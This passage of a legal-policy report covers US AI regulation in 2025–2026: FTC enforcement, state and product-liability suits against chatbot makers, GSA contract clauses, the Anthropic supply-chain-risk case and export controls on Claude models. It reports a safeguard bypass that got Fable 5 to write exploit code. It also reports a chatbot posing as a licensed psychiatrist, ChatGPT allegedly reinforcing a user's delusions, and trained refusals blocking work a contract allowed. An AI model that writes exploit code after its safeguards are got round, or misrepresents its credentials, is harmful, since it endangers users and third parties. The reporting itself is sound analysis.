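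Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and to seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December the commission voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* listed three situations in which a supplier may be liable for its customers' deception: it provides deceptive marketing material, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The commissioners found none of these in the complaint and no adequate evidence of injury. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) called the decision "a green light for scammers".

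The commission was right that the original complaint was thin. The agency could have looked for the reviews online and alleged that Rytr had reason to know what its heaviest users were doing. But the statute also covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, and the usage figures supported a respectable argument that Rytr's did. Ferguson's comparison with pencils also proves less than he wanted, because the order banned a dedicated review generator and let Rytr keep the rest of its writing assistant. The order would not have covered a general-purpose chatbot that writes a fake review when a user asks for one.

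The 2025 reasoning still leaves frontier developers exposed because many of them monitor their services for misuse. A developer that discovers an account running a scam and continues to serve it has the knowledge that the commissioners found missing in Rytr's case.

### The approach since 2025

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC pursues false statements about AI products but has cut back enforcement over what the products can do. In one recent case, a media company and two partners marketed a service that they said targeted ads by listening to people's conversations through smart devices. According to the FTC, they had no such technology and were reselling email lists. The media company agreed to pay $880,000 and each partner $25,000, partly for falsely claiming to eavesdrop.

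The FTC also settled with FBA Machine, one of the companies in the 2024 sweep, for a $15.7 million judgment, part of which it suspended because the defendants could not pay. Air AI, which had made unsupported claims about its business opportunities, accepted an $18 million judgment. In July 2026 the commission proposed that steering a model's answers away from accuracy without disclosing it should also count as deception. None of the recent cases DiResta describes resembles Rite Aid, where the FTC mainly charged the company with using a system carelessly, not with making false claims about it.

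Enforcing rules against deception is easy to defend legally, because officials can compare an advertisement with a test result without deciding how safe a model should be. But a company that releases a dangerous model can avoid liability for deception by making no claims about its safety, unless its silence is itself misleading.

### What the FTC can order

Most of these cases end in a *consent order*, a settlement in which the company accepts restrictions, usually for 20 years and usually without admitting that it broke the law. If the company later violates the order, the FTC can seek penalties. Rite Aid accepted an order in 2010 over its handling of personal information, and in 2023 the FTC also accused it of violating that order. Settlements leave the law uncertain because no judge rules on the FTC's legal theory. Holyoak complained in her Rytr dissent that other companies follow such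 settlements anyway because they fear the FTC will pursue them next.

The FTC banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built with them. The FTC had used this remedy, known as *model deletion*, in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial-recognition software on users' pictures. Deleting only the pictures would have let Everalbum keep the software trained on them.

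A company loses little by deleting a small face-matching model. A frontier model may have learned from trillions of words, and its developer usually can't remove the influence of a few wrongly obtained files without training it again. The FTC would have to choose between destroying a model that millions of people use and letting the developer keep the benefit of its violation. The 1980 statement requires the commission to consider a remedy's burden on society, including reduced incentives to innovate. The commission would therefore probably accept a lesser remedy, such as filters or deletion of the files from future training sets, unless much of what the model learned came from unlawful data.

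Money is harder for the FTC to obtain. For decades it asked federal courts to make companies return what they had taken from consumers, relying on a provision that lets it seek a "permanent injunction". In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a payday lending case, the Supreme Court unanimously held that this provision does not authorise monetary relief. The FTC can still seek money from companies that break one of its specific rules, which helps explain the large judgments against sellers of business opportunities. It can also seek up to $51,744 per violation from those who knowingly break its rule on fake reviews, according to Consumer Reports.

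To obtain refunds where no rule applies, the FTC must win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A lie about accuracy may meet that standard, but careless deployment of a new technology usually won't, so *AMG* matters most where the FTC is extending the law furthest. The Rite Aid settlement included no refunds for the shoppers whom employees had wrongly accused.

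### State enforcers

Every state has a law against deceptive practices, and many also ban unfair ones. Morgan Lewis' *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026) explains that these statutes are powerful because they often allow penalties for each violation, attorneys general need not prove that any individual lost money, and companies often struggle to move the cases to federal court.

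In 2024 the Texas attorney general used these powers against Pieces Technologies over its claims about the accuracy of a tool it sold to hospitals for summarising patients' records. He took no action against the four hospitals that used the tool. In December 2025 a group of 42 attorneys general urged developers to do more to protect the public from harmful chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice*. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion-chatbot service Character.AI, under the state's consumer protection law.

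Pennsylvania sued the same company on 1 May 2026, but under a different kind of statute. The Shapiro Administration announced that the Department of State, which licenses professionals, brought the suit under the Medical Practice Act. PYMNTS wrongly attributes it to the attorney general. An investigator had opened an account and talked to "Emilie", a character described as a "Doctor of psychiatry". According to Spotlight PA (2026), the chatbot claimed to have trained at Imperial College London and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a fake licence number. Levy (2026) reports that the state asked the Commonwealth Court to order the company to stop.

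Character Technologies points to disclaimers telling users that its characters are fictional. Under a deception statute, the case would depend largely on whether these disclaimers worked. The FTC has taken the view since 1983 that a pro forma disclaimer may not correct a misleading message, and a chatbot that recites a licence number directly contradicts the disclaimer above it. Pennsylvania can avoid much of that argument under the Medical Practice Act, which bans people and companies from holding themselves out as licensed when they are not, whether or not any patient believed them or was harmed.

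The company's better defence is that it never held itself out as a medical professional. Users can create characters on the service, and the company may argue that a chatbot role-playing a psychiatrist is not practising medicine, just as an actor in a hospital drama is not. But an actor does not answer an audience member's questions about her own depression. If the court accepts Pennsylvania's theory, other licensing laws, such as those for lawyers and financial advisers, could also apply to general-purpose chatbots.

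### Whether a chatbot is a product

People injured by a chatbot often sue under *product liability*, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product can be defective in its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. The law developed around physical goods, and courts have usually treated services and ideas differently.

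In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable for its errors. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product too. A chatbot resembles both a book and a chart, because its output is mostly words and people use it as a tool.

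The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of reliable age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

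Conway's line between design and ideas is workable when the alleged defect is a missing age check, but harder to apply when the harm comes from the answer itself. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a mushroom is edible, the error looks like the one in *Winter*. The user's lawyer would have to argue that the design was defective, perhaps because the developer could have made the model refuse to identify wild mushrooms from a description. Lawyers could describe almost any bad answer as a design defect in this way, since developers shape a model's answers through training. Courts will have to decide when to accept that argument.

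No jury decided whether the app was defective, because Garcia and other families agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character Technologies and Google, which was also a defendant. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, though they may find it persuasive.

Later suits extended the argument from companion apps to general-purpose models. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT was badly designed and lacked warnings and that the company was negligent. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more suits against the company followed in California the same month. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT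 had reinforced his delusions about her.

The Adams case is especially relevant to the dangers of frontier models because Adams was not the user. Product liability can protect bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, and a user's agreement to the terms of service does not bind them. Causation is the greater obstacle, because the estate must show that the product's design contributed to a killing that another person chose to commit. A hospital suing over a cyberattack that criminals carried out with a model's help would face the same difficulty.

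### Whether a safety policy is a promise

Several frontier developers publish safety frameworks in which they commit to test new models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards before releasing models that cross a threshold. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons. A competitor then launches a product, and the developer releases its next model without running the tests but leaves the promise on its website.

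Deception law can plausibly cover this. The FTC's 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices, and the commission has long pursued companies that break their own privacy policies. Its 2010 case against Rite Aid is a close parallel, because the company had claimed to take reasonable measures to protect personal information and the FTC alleged that it had not. If the developer in the example also tells customers that the new model went through its full safety process, it has made a false statement about a past event, and the case is much the same as Workado's.

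A deception case is harder if the developer has said nothing beyond its published framework. The developer may reply that a framework is a statement of intention, that plans change and that few customers read forty pages on biological risk. The FTC can answer that leaving the policy online after abandoning it misrepresents what the developer does now. The wording also matters, because "we will not release" is a commitment, while a lawyer could defend "we aim to evaluate, where appropriate" after almost any release.

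Materiality is the hardest part of the test. The FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, but by safety it has mostly meant the buyer's safety. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails is in no more danger than anyone else if the developer skips a test for biological weapons. The developer could try to rebut the presumption with evidence that subscribers choose models on price and quality. Business customers would be more useful witnesses for the FTC, especially if the developer's sales staff had sent them the framework when they asked about risk.

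The developer could also amend the framework the day before release, and new customers would see an accurate document. Existing subscribers might complain that they signed up under the old one, and the FTC has acted against companies that applied weaker privacy terms to data they had already collected. But those companies' customers could not take their data back, whereas a subscriber who dislikes a new safety policy can cancel.

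Even if the FTC won, it would be unlikely to obtain money after *AMG*, and the order might only forbid the developer to misdescribe its testing. The developer could comply by testing its models or by deleting the promise. A state attorney general could threaten large civil penalties. California allows up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law, so if a court counted each of a million subscribers as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though judges have wide discretion to set a far lower sum.

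Such a penalty would fall only on developers that had made specific promises, so lawyers would advise their clients to write vaguer frameworks or none at all. A few states now require the largest developers to publish a framework, which rules out publishing none in those states.

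## Supply-chain risk and contract terms: government purchasing as AI policy

An AI developer can drop a safety promise on its website more easily than one written into a customer's contract. The federal government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, more than any other buyer in the world, and its officials can use that money to get AI companies to do things that no statute requires.

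An agency can write a condition into a contract, such as a ban on training models with government data. It can require the contractor to impose the same condition on its own suppliers through a *flow-down* clause, which binds companies that have no contract with the government. It can also exclude a supplier by refusing to buy its products and forbidding contractors to use them in government work. Presidents have long used purchasing to pursue broader policy aims. An executive order that Congress never voted on required federal contractors to take affirmative action in hiring from 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Those contractors employed about a fifth of American workers.

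A company that rejects the government's purchasing terms loses the sale but, unlike one that disobeys a regulation, breaks no law. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court compared the government to a private business that may choose its suppliers and set its terms.

Courts have been less tolerant when officials use purchasing to govern how companies run the rest of their business. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from giving large contracts to employers that permanently replaced striking workers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the order down a year later because it set labour policy for a large part of the economy and conflicted with federal labour law. Since 1996 the Supreme Court has also held that the First Amendment protects contractors whom officials drop in retaliation for their speech.

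### A contract clause for AI

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from. On 6 March 2026 it released a draft AI clause, 552.239-7001. According to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), GSA released it in a periodic update of its standard contracts, without the notice-and-comment procedure for regulations, and gave companies very little time to respond. GSA published a revised version on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The March draft covered contracts for AI capabilities in general, while the June draft, according to PilieroMazza (2026), applies only where a large language model processes government data.

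The March draft gave the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause also prevailed over the supplier's commercial terms, so the law firm Baker Botts concluded that it overrode vendors' safety policies. If a developer banned customers from using its model to infer people's religion from their messages, for example, an agency could have ignored that ban wherever no law prohibited the practice. GSA retreated from this licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also added protections for contractors, including written notice and a chance to fix a breach before an agency ends a contract for cause.

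GSA also softened its rules on American AI. In April 2025, memo M-25-22 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had told agencies to favour AI made in the United States. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), drew on the memo and defined American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It also banned components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, objected to the ban. The ban would apparently have disqualified an American chatbot that depended on an open-source library maintained by a programmer in Berlin.

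The June draft replaced the ban with a preference for language models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate. Incorporation is easy to check but reveals little about where a model came from. If a Delaware company adapted a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, officials would have to decide who had "developed" the result.

### The neutrality order

GSA's "unbiased AI" duties come from Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires it not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers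 may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because a vendor broke these terms, the vendor pays to remove the system.

In memo M-26-04 of December 2025, OMB told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and model cards, which summarise how a model works and how its developer tested it. A vendor can satisfy much of this by disclosing its test results and the instructions it gives the model, without handing over the weights.

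Disclosure is the most workable part of the order, because neutrality is hard to test. An agency could ask a model mirrored questions about the two main parties and compare the answers for tone and length. But if the facts favour one side, a truthful answer will look partisan to the other, and the order does not settle whether truthfulness or neutrality then takes priority.

GSA made neutrality a contractual duty, and the June draft extends the clause's duties to developers, operators and integrators who never signed the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Baker Botts had illustrated the problem in the March draft with a hypothetical 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI supplier obeyed every provision,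 although it had accepted the supplier's standard terms with a click and could not negotiate them. CGP raised the same objection to the June draft in August, saying that companies that only use or integrate someone else's model cannot generally guarantee its neutrality.

Flow-down clauses work best on suppliers that need federal sales. If a large developer declines the terms, a small company that builds on its model has to find another model or stop selling to the government.

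The June text was still a proposal when comments closed on 3 August 2026. According to Parker Poe (2026), GSA could adopt it through formal rulemaking or as a *deviation*, an authorised departure from the standard purchasing rules.

### Excluding a supplier as a security risk

Excluding a supplier is the government's harshest purchasing tool. In 2017 the government ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, for fear that the Russian government could exploit it. The next year Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from its contractors' work on them.

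The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the two parts of the statutory definition of *supply-chain risk*. First, there must be a risk that "any person" will sabotage an information-technology product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it during its design, operation or another stage of its life. Second, the person must do so in a way that would "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function or the information on it. Both parts would clearly apply if a foreign intelligence service paid a programmer to hide a back door in a router.

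Before excluding a supplier, the agency head must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures "are not reasonably available". The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency head can postpone both if the need is urgent. The supplier then has 60 days to challenge the exclusion, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear the case.

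The military also has an older exclusion power under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and this difference in wording mattered a great deal in 2026.

### The dispute over Claude

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration later renamed the Department of War, included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such language.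 Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it received notice on 4 March but did not see the determination until 19 March.

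Amodei refused on the grounds that frontier models are not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that mass surveillance at home threatens the liberties the military exists to defend. The department replied that it sought only lawful uses. How much that assurance protects people depends on the law, and ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, argued that existing law is inadequate. They wrote that agencies already hold enormous collections of sensitive data, which AI can turn into profiles of individuals.

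The department's case was about who should control military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, a supplier's unelected employees would decide what counted as "mass surveillance" in the middle of an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the department in court, makes this argument well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a mission-critical vendor keeping control over lawful military uses.

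Hegseth relied largely on a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Media reports that the company itself submitted described concerns it had raised with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

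### The majority's reasoning

On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas began with the definition's wording, reading "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Neither reading requires a bad motive. He assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

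He then applied those meanings to the facts. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. On his reading, the company therefore manipulates Claude's design to deny some of its functions. The argument with Palantir had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

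Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It told the court that it could not alter Claude once the model was running on classified military networks (AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026)). If so, Anthropic could not sabotage the copy already in use. Katsas focused on later versions, because Anthropic shapes each one through training and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He had made the same point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI would be totally different in three months (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

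This is the strongest step in the majority's argument. Unlike a rifle, which a buyer can inspect and keep for decades, a frontier model leaves its buyer dependent on the supplier's choices every few months.

The next requirement was that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. The department might have restricted Claude only in weapons or intelligence systems, where a refusal could cost lives. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every use by every contractor. This step is weaker, because a narrower measure nearly always takes longer to design than a total ban. If delay and expense are enough to justify the ban, the requirement will rarely prevent one.

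The department had skipped advance notice, citing urgency. The majority held that any error was harmless because the department sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The judges also rejected Anthropic's due-process claim, holding that the need for speed justified a hearing after the exclusion rather than before it.

Anthropic also claimed that the department had punished it for its views on AI safety. Katsas agreed that its advocacy was protected speech and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but he found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. He relied on the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had kept buying from it. In January Amodei published an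 article calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the department went on negotiating. It acted against the company only after he refused the contract term.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the May hearing, Judge Karen Henderson had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the department", Axios reported. In her dissent, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to address the First Amendment.

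Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the verbs around it. Congress listed it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She read the legislative history as also concerned with "nefarious actors". Anthropic had openly told its customer what Claude was not for, and Henderson found nothing in the Act that covered "honest and upfront enforcement" of such limits.

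She also argued that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department dislikes would be certain to "manipulate" its product, so the finding of risk would be automatic. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or face the same designation.

Each side has a textual point that the other can't easily answer. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although section 3252 already offered the narrower "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one verb. But every manufacturer "skillfully arranges" its product. If that were enough, "sabotage" and the other specific verbs would add almost nothing, and a software company that limited a licence to 500 users would be denying a function to the 501st. I think Henderson's reading is better because it gives every word some effect.

 

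The definition also determines how much judges will defer to officials. Under *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still give officials wide latitude in deciding whether a particular supplier endangers national security, and Katsas invoked that latitude. If the definition covers nearly every supplier, almost every remaining dispute is about whether the supplier is dangerous, and on that question judges defer.

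### The parallel case in California

Hegseth had relied on both statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The section 3252 case went to Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case. It also covered President Trump's instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors must cut all commercial ties with the company. To illustrate the reach of Trump's instruction, Lin's March order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts using Claude to design its website. Lin noted that the government had never before applied the supply-chain label to a domestic company.

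In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March. She set it aside on 27 August, after the government had produced its full justification, a record she called "slim". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and ruled for the company on every claim except its claim that the president had exceeded his authority.

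The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but the two courts disagreed about motive. The majority's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not provoke the department, but it is weaker at explaining the severity of the response. A buyer who can't agree on terms usually stops buying, and Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who supported Anthropic in court, observes that the government could have done that at any time. The order that contractors cut even unrelated ties with the company did nothing to make Claude more dependable in military systems, and it fits punishment better than caution. Lin considered that order, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

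On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and excuses him from giving the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the threat were available. The court had not acted on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force while the petition is pending.

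### Usage limits, sabotage and hidden defects

Sabotage and a supplier's usage policy can both leave the buyer with a product that will not do something, but the main difference is that the buyer knows about the policy. A back door works because it is hidden, and supply-chain law exists largely because an agency can't inspect every component it buys. An agency that sees a ban on autonomous weapons in a contract can negotiate, buy elsewhere or accept it. The department had bought Claude with such limits.

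A trained refusal is closer to a hidden defect. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to combine phone records to find a militia commander abroad. The contract allows it, but the model, which Anthropic trains to respect privacy, declines. Neither party intended that result, and the analyst discovers it only when the work is needed. Katsas and Rao were right to worry about how opaque Claude is. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and none can list every refusal in advance. A supplier that had signed the "all lawful uses" term could deliver a model with the same flaw, so the flaw is a reason to test every supplier's models and keep a backup.

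Michael feared that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during an operation to get its way, which would resemble sabotage even if the company announced it beforehand. The evidence for this was an executive's question to a contractor. The evidence against it was that the company could not reach copies of Claude on classified networks. The department could have addressed the remaining risk in the contract, for instance by requiring a guaranteed period of service for each version and notice of any change in its training.

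By this report's definitions, the exclusion was a conversion because officials took a rule made to keep out hidden interference and used it against a supplier that openly refused a contract term. The majority would say that officials followed the rule's plain meaning.

### The limits of purchasing power

Anthropic could still sell Claude commercially after the department excluded it. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the designation covers only the department's own contracts, so a defence contractor may still use Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026) explains that the government conceded in court that Hegseth's ban on all commercial ties had no legal effect. Three months after the designation, Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public, and a different department later interrupted the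 release with an export order.

A developer excluded from government contracts can still be hurt by losing other customers. Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than its share of a $200 million contract, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A smaller developer might have given in to the government. In April the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, describing the harm as "relatively contained" compared with the military's needs in an active conflict.

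Purchasing gives the government no leverage over a developer that sells only to consumers, or over a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights for anyone to download. An agency also cannot set terms for a company it has excluded. Officials could use contracts to improve safety more widely, for example by buying only models that independent evaluators had tested for whether they help users make biological weapons. A developer usually sells much the same model to everyone, so other customers would benefit from those tests too. But buyers bargain first for their own needs, and in 2026 the Pentagon and, for a few months, GSA used their bargaining power to remove developers' limits on what the government could do with a model.

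## Export: when access to a model counts as sending it abroad

The Commerce Department can restrict what a company sells even when the department isn't a customer, and exporting without a required licence can bring criminal penalties. In June 2026 the department used this power on two Anthropic models, although customers used them over the internet and never received a copy. Whether the law allowed that depends largely on whether a company "exports" a model when the model answers a foreigner's question.

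### How export control works

Export rules start with the *item*, which can be a physical good, software or *technology*, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Nearly everything made in the United States is subject to the Export Administration Regulations, but most items can go to most countries without a licence. Officials list the sensitive ones and give each type an Export Control Classification Number. The most advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, in which 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment, while an E in place of the A would mean technology. An exporter checks the number against the destination, and may find that it can ship a chip to Britain without a licence but needs one to ship the same chip to China.

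Other rules depend on the buyer or the purpose. Even if an ordinary pump isn't on any list, a company needs a licence to export it if it knows the pump is for a foreign missile programme, or if the buyer is on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that officials consider a security risk. Lawyers call these *catch-all* rules, and Cremean (2026) counts deemed exports among them.

A *deemed export* is a release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Suppose an Indian engineer on a work visa joins a chip company in Arizona and opens a file of controlled manufacturing instructions. Under the law, the company has exported the file to India, although the file never left Arizona. A colleague with a green card could open the same file without causing an export, because permanent residents don't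 count as foreign persons.

When a company applies for a licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application alongside Commerce. Commerce usually announces new controls in a published rule, but it can use an is-informed letter instead.

### From chips to model weights

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, mainly to China. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, so American officials could limit what Chinese laboratories built without having authority over them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the expansion since then as uneven but clear in its direction. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the policy from hardware to models. It created a worldwide licensing system for chips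 and a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted weights published for anyone to download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic made it available only to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend their software. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters journalist Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

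Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central sentence, which required the company, until further notice, to have a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both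 models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the government on 14 June, asking it to lift the restrictions. President Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day. Lutnick's letter did not restore access to Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came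 back first, presumably because officials could check a list of its users.

Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had also committed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

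### Security grounds and objections

The letter's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. Lutnick did not mention the bypass. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a different account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a credible partner of both Anthropic and the administration had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Semafor reports another worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China.

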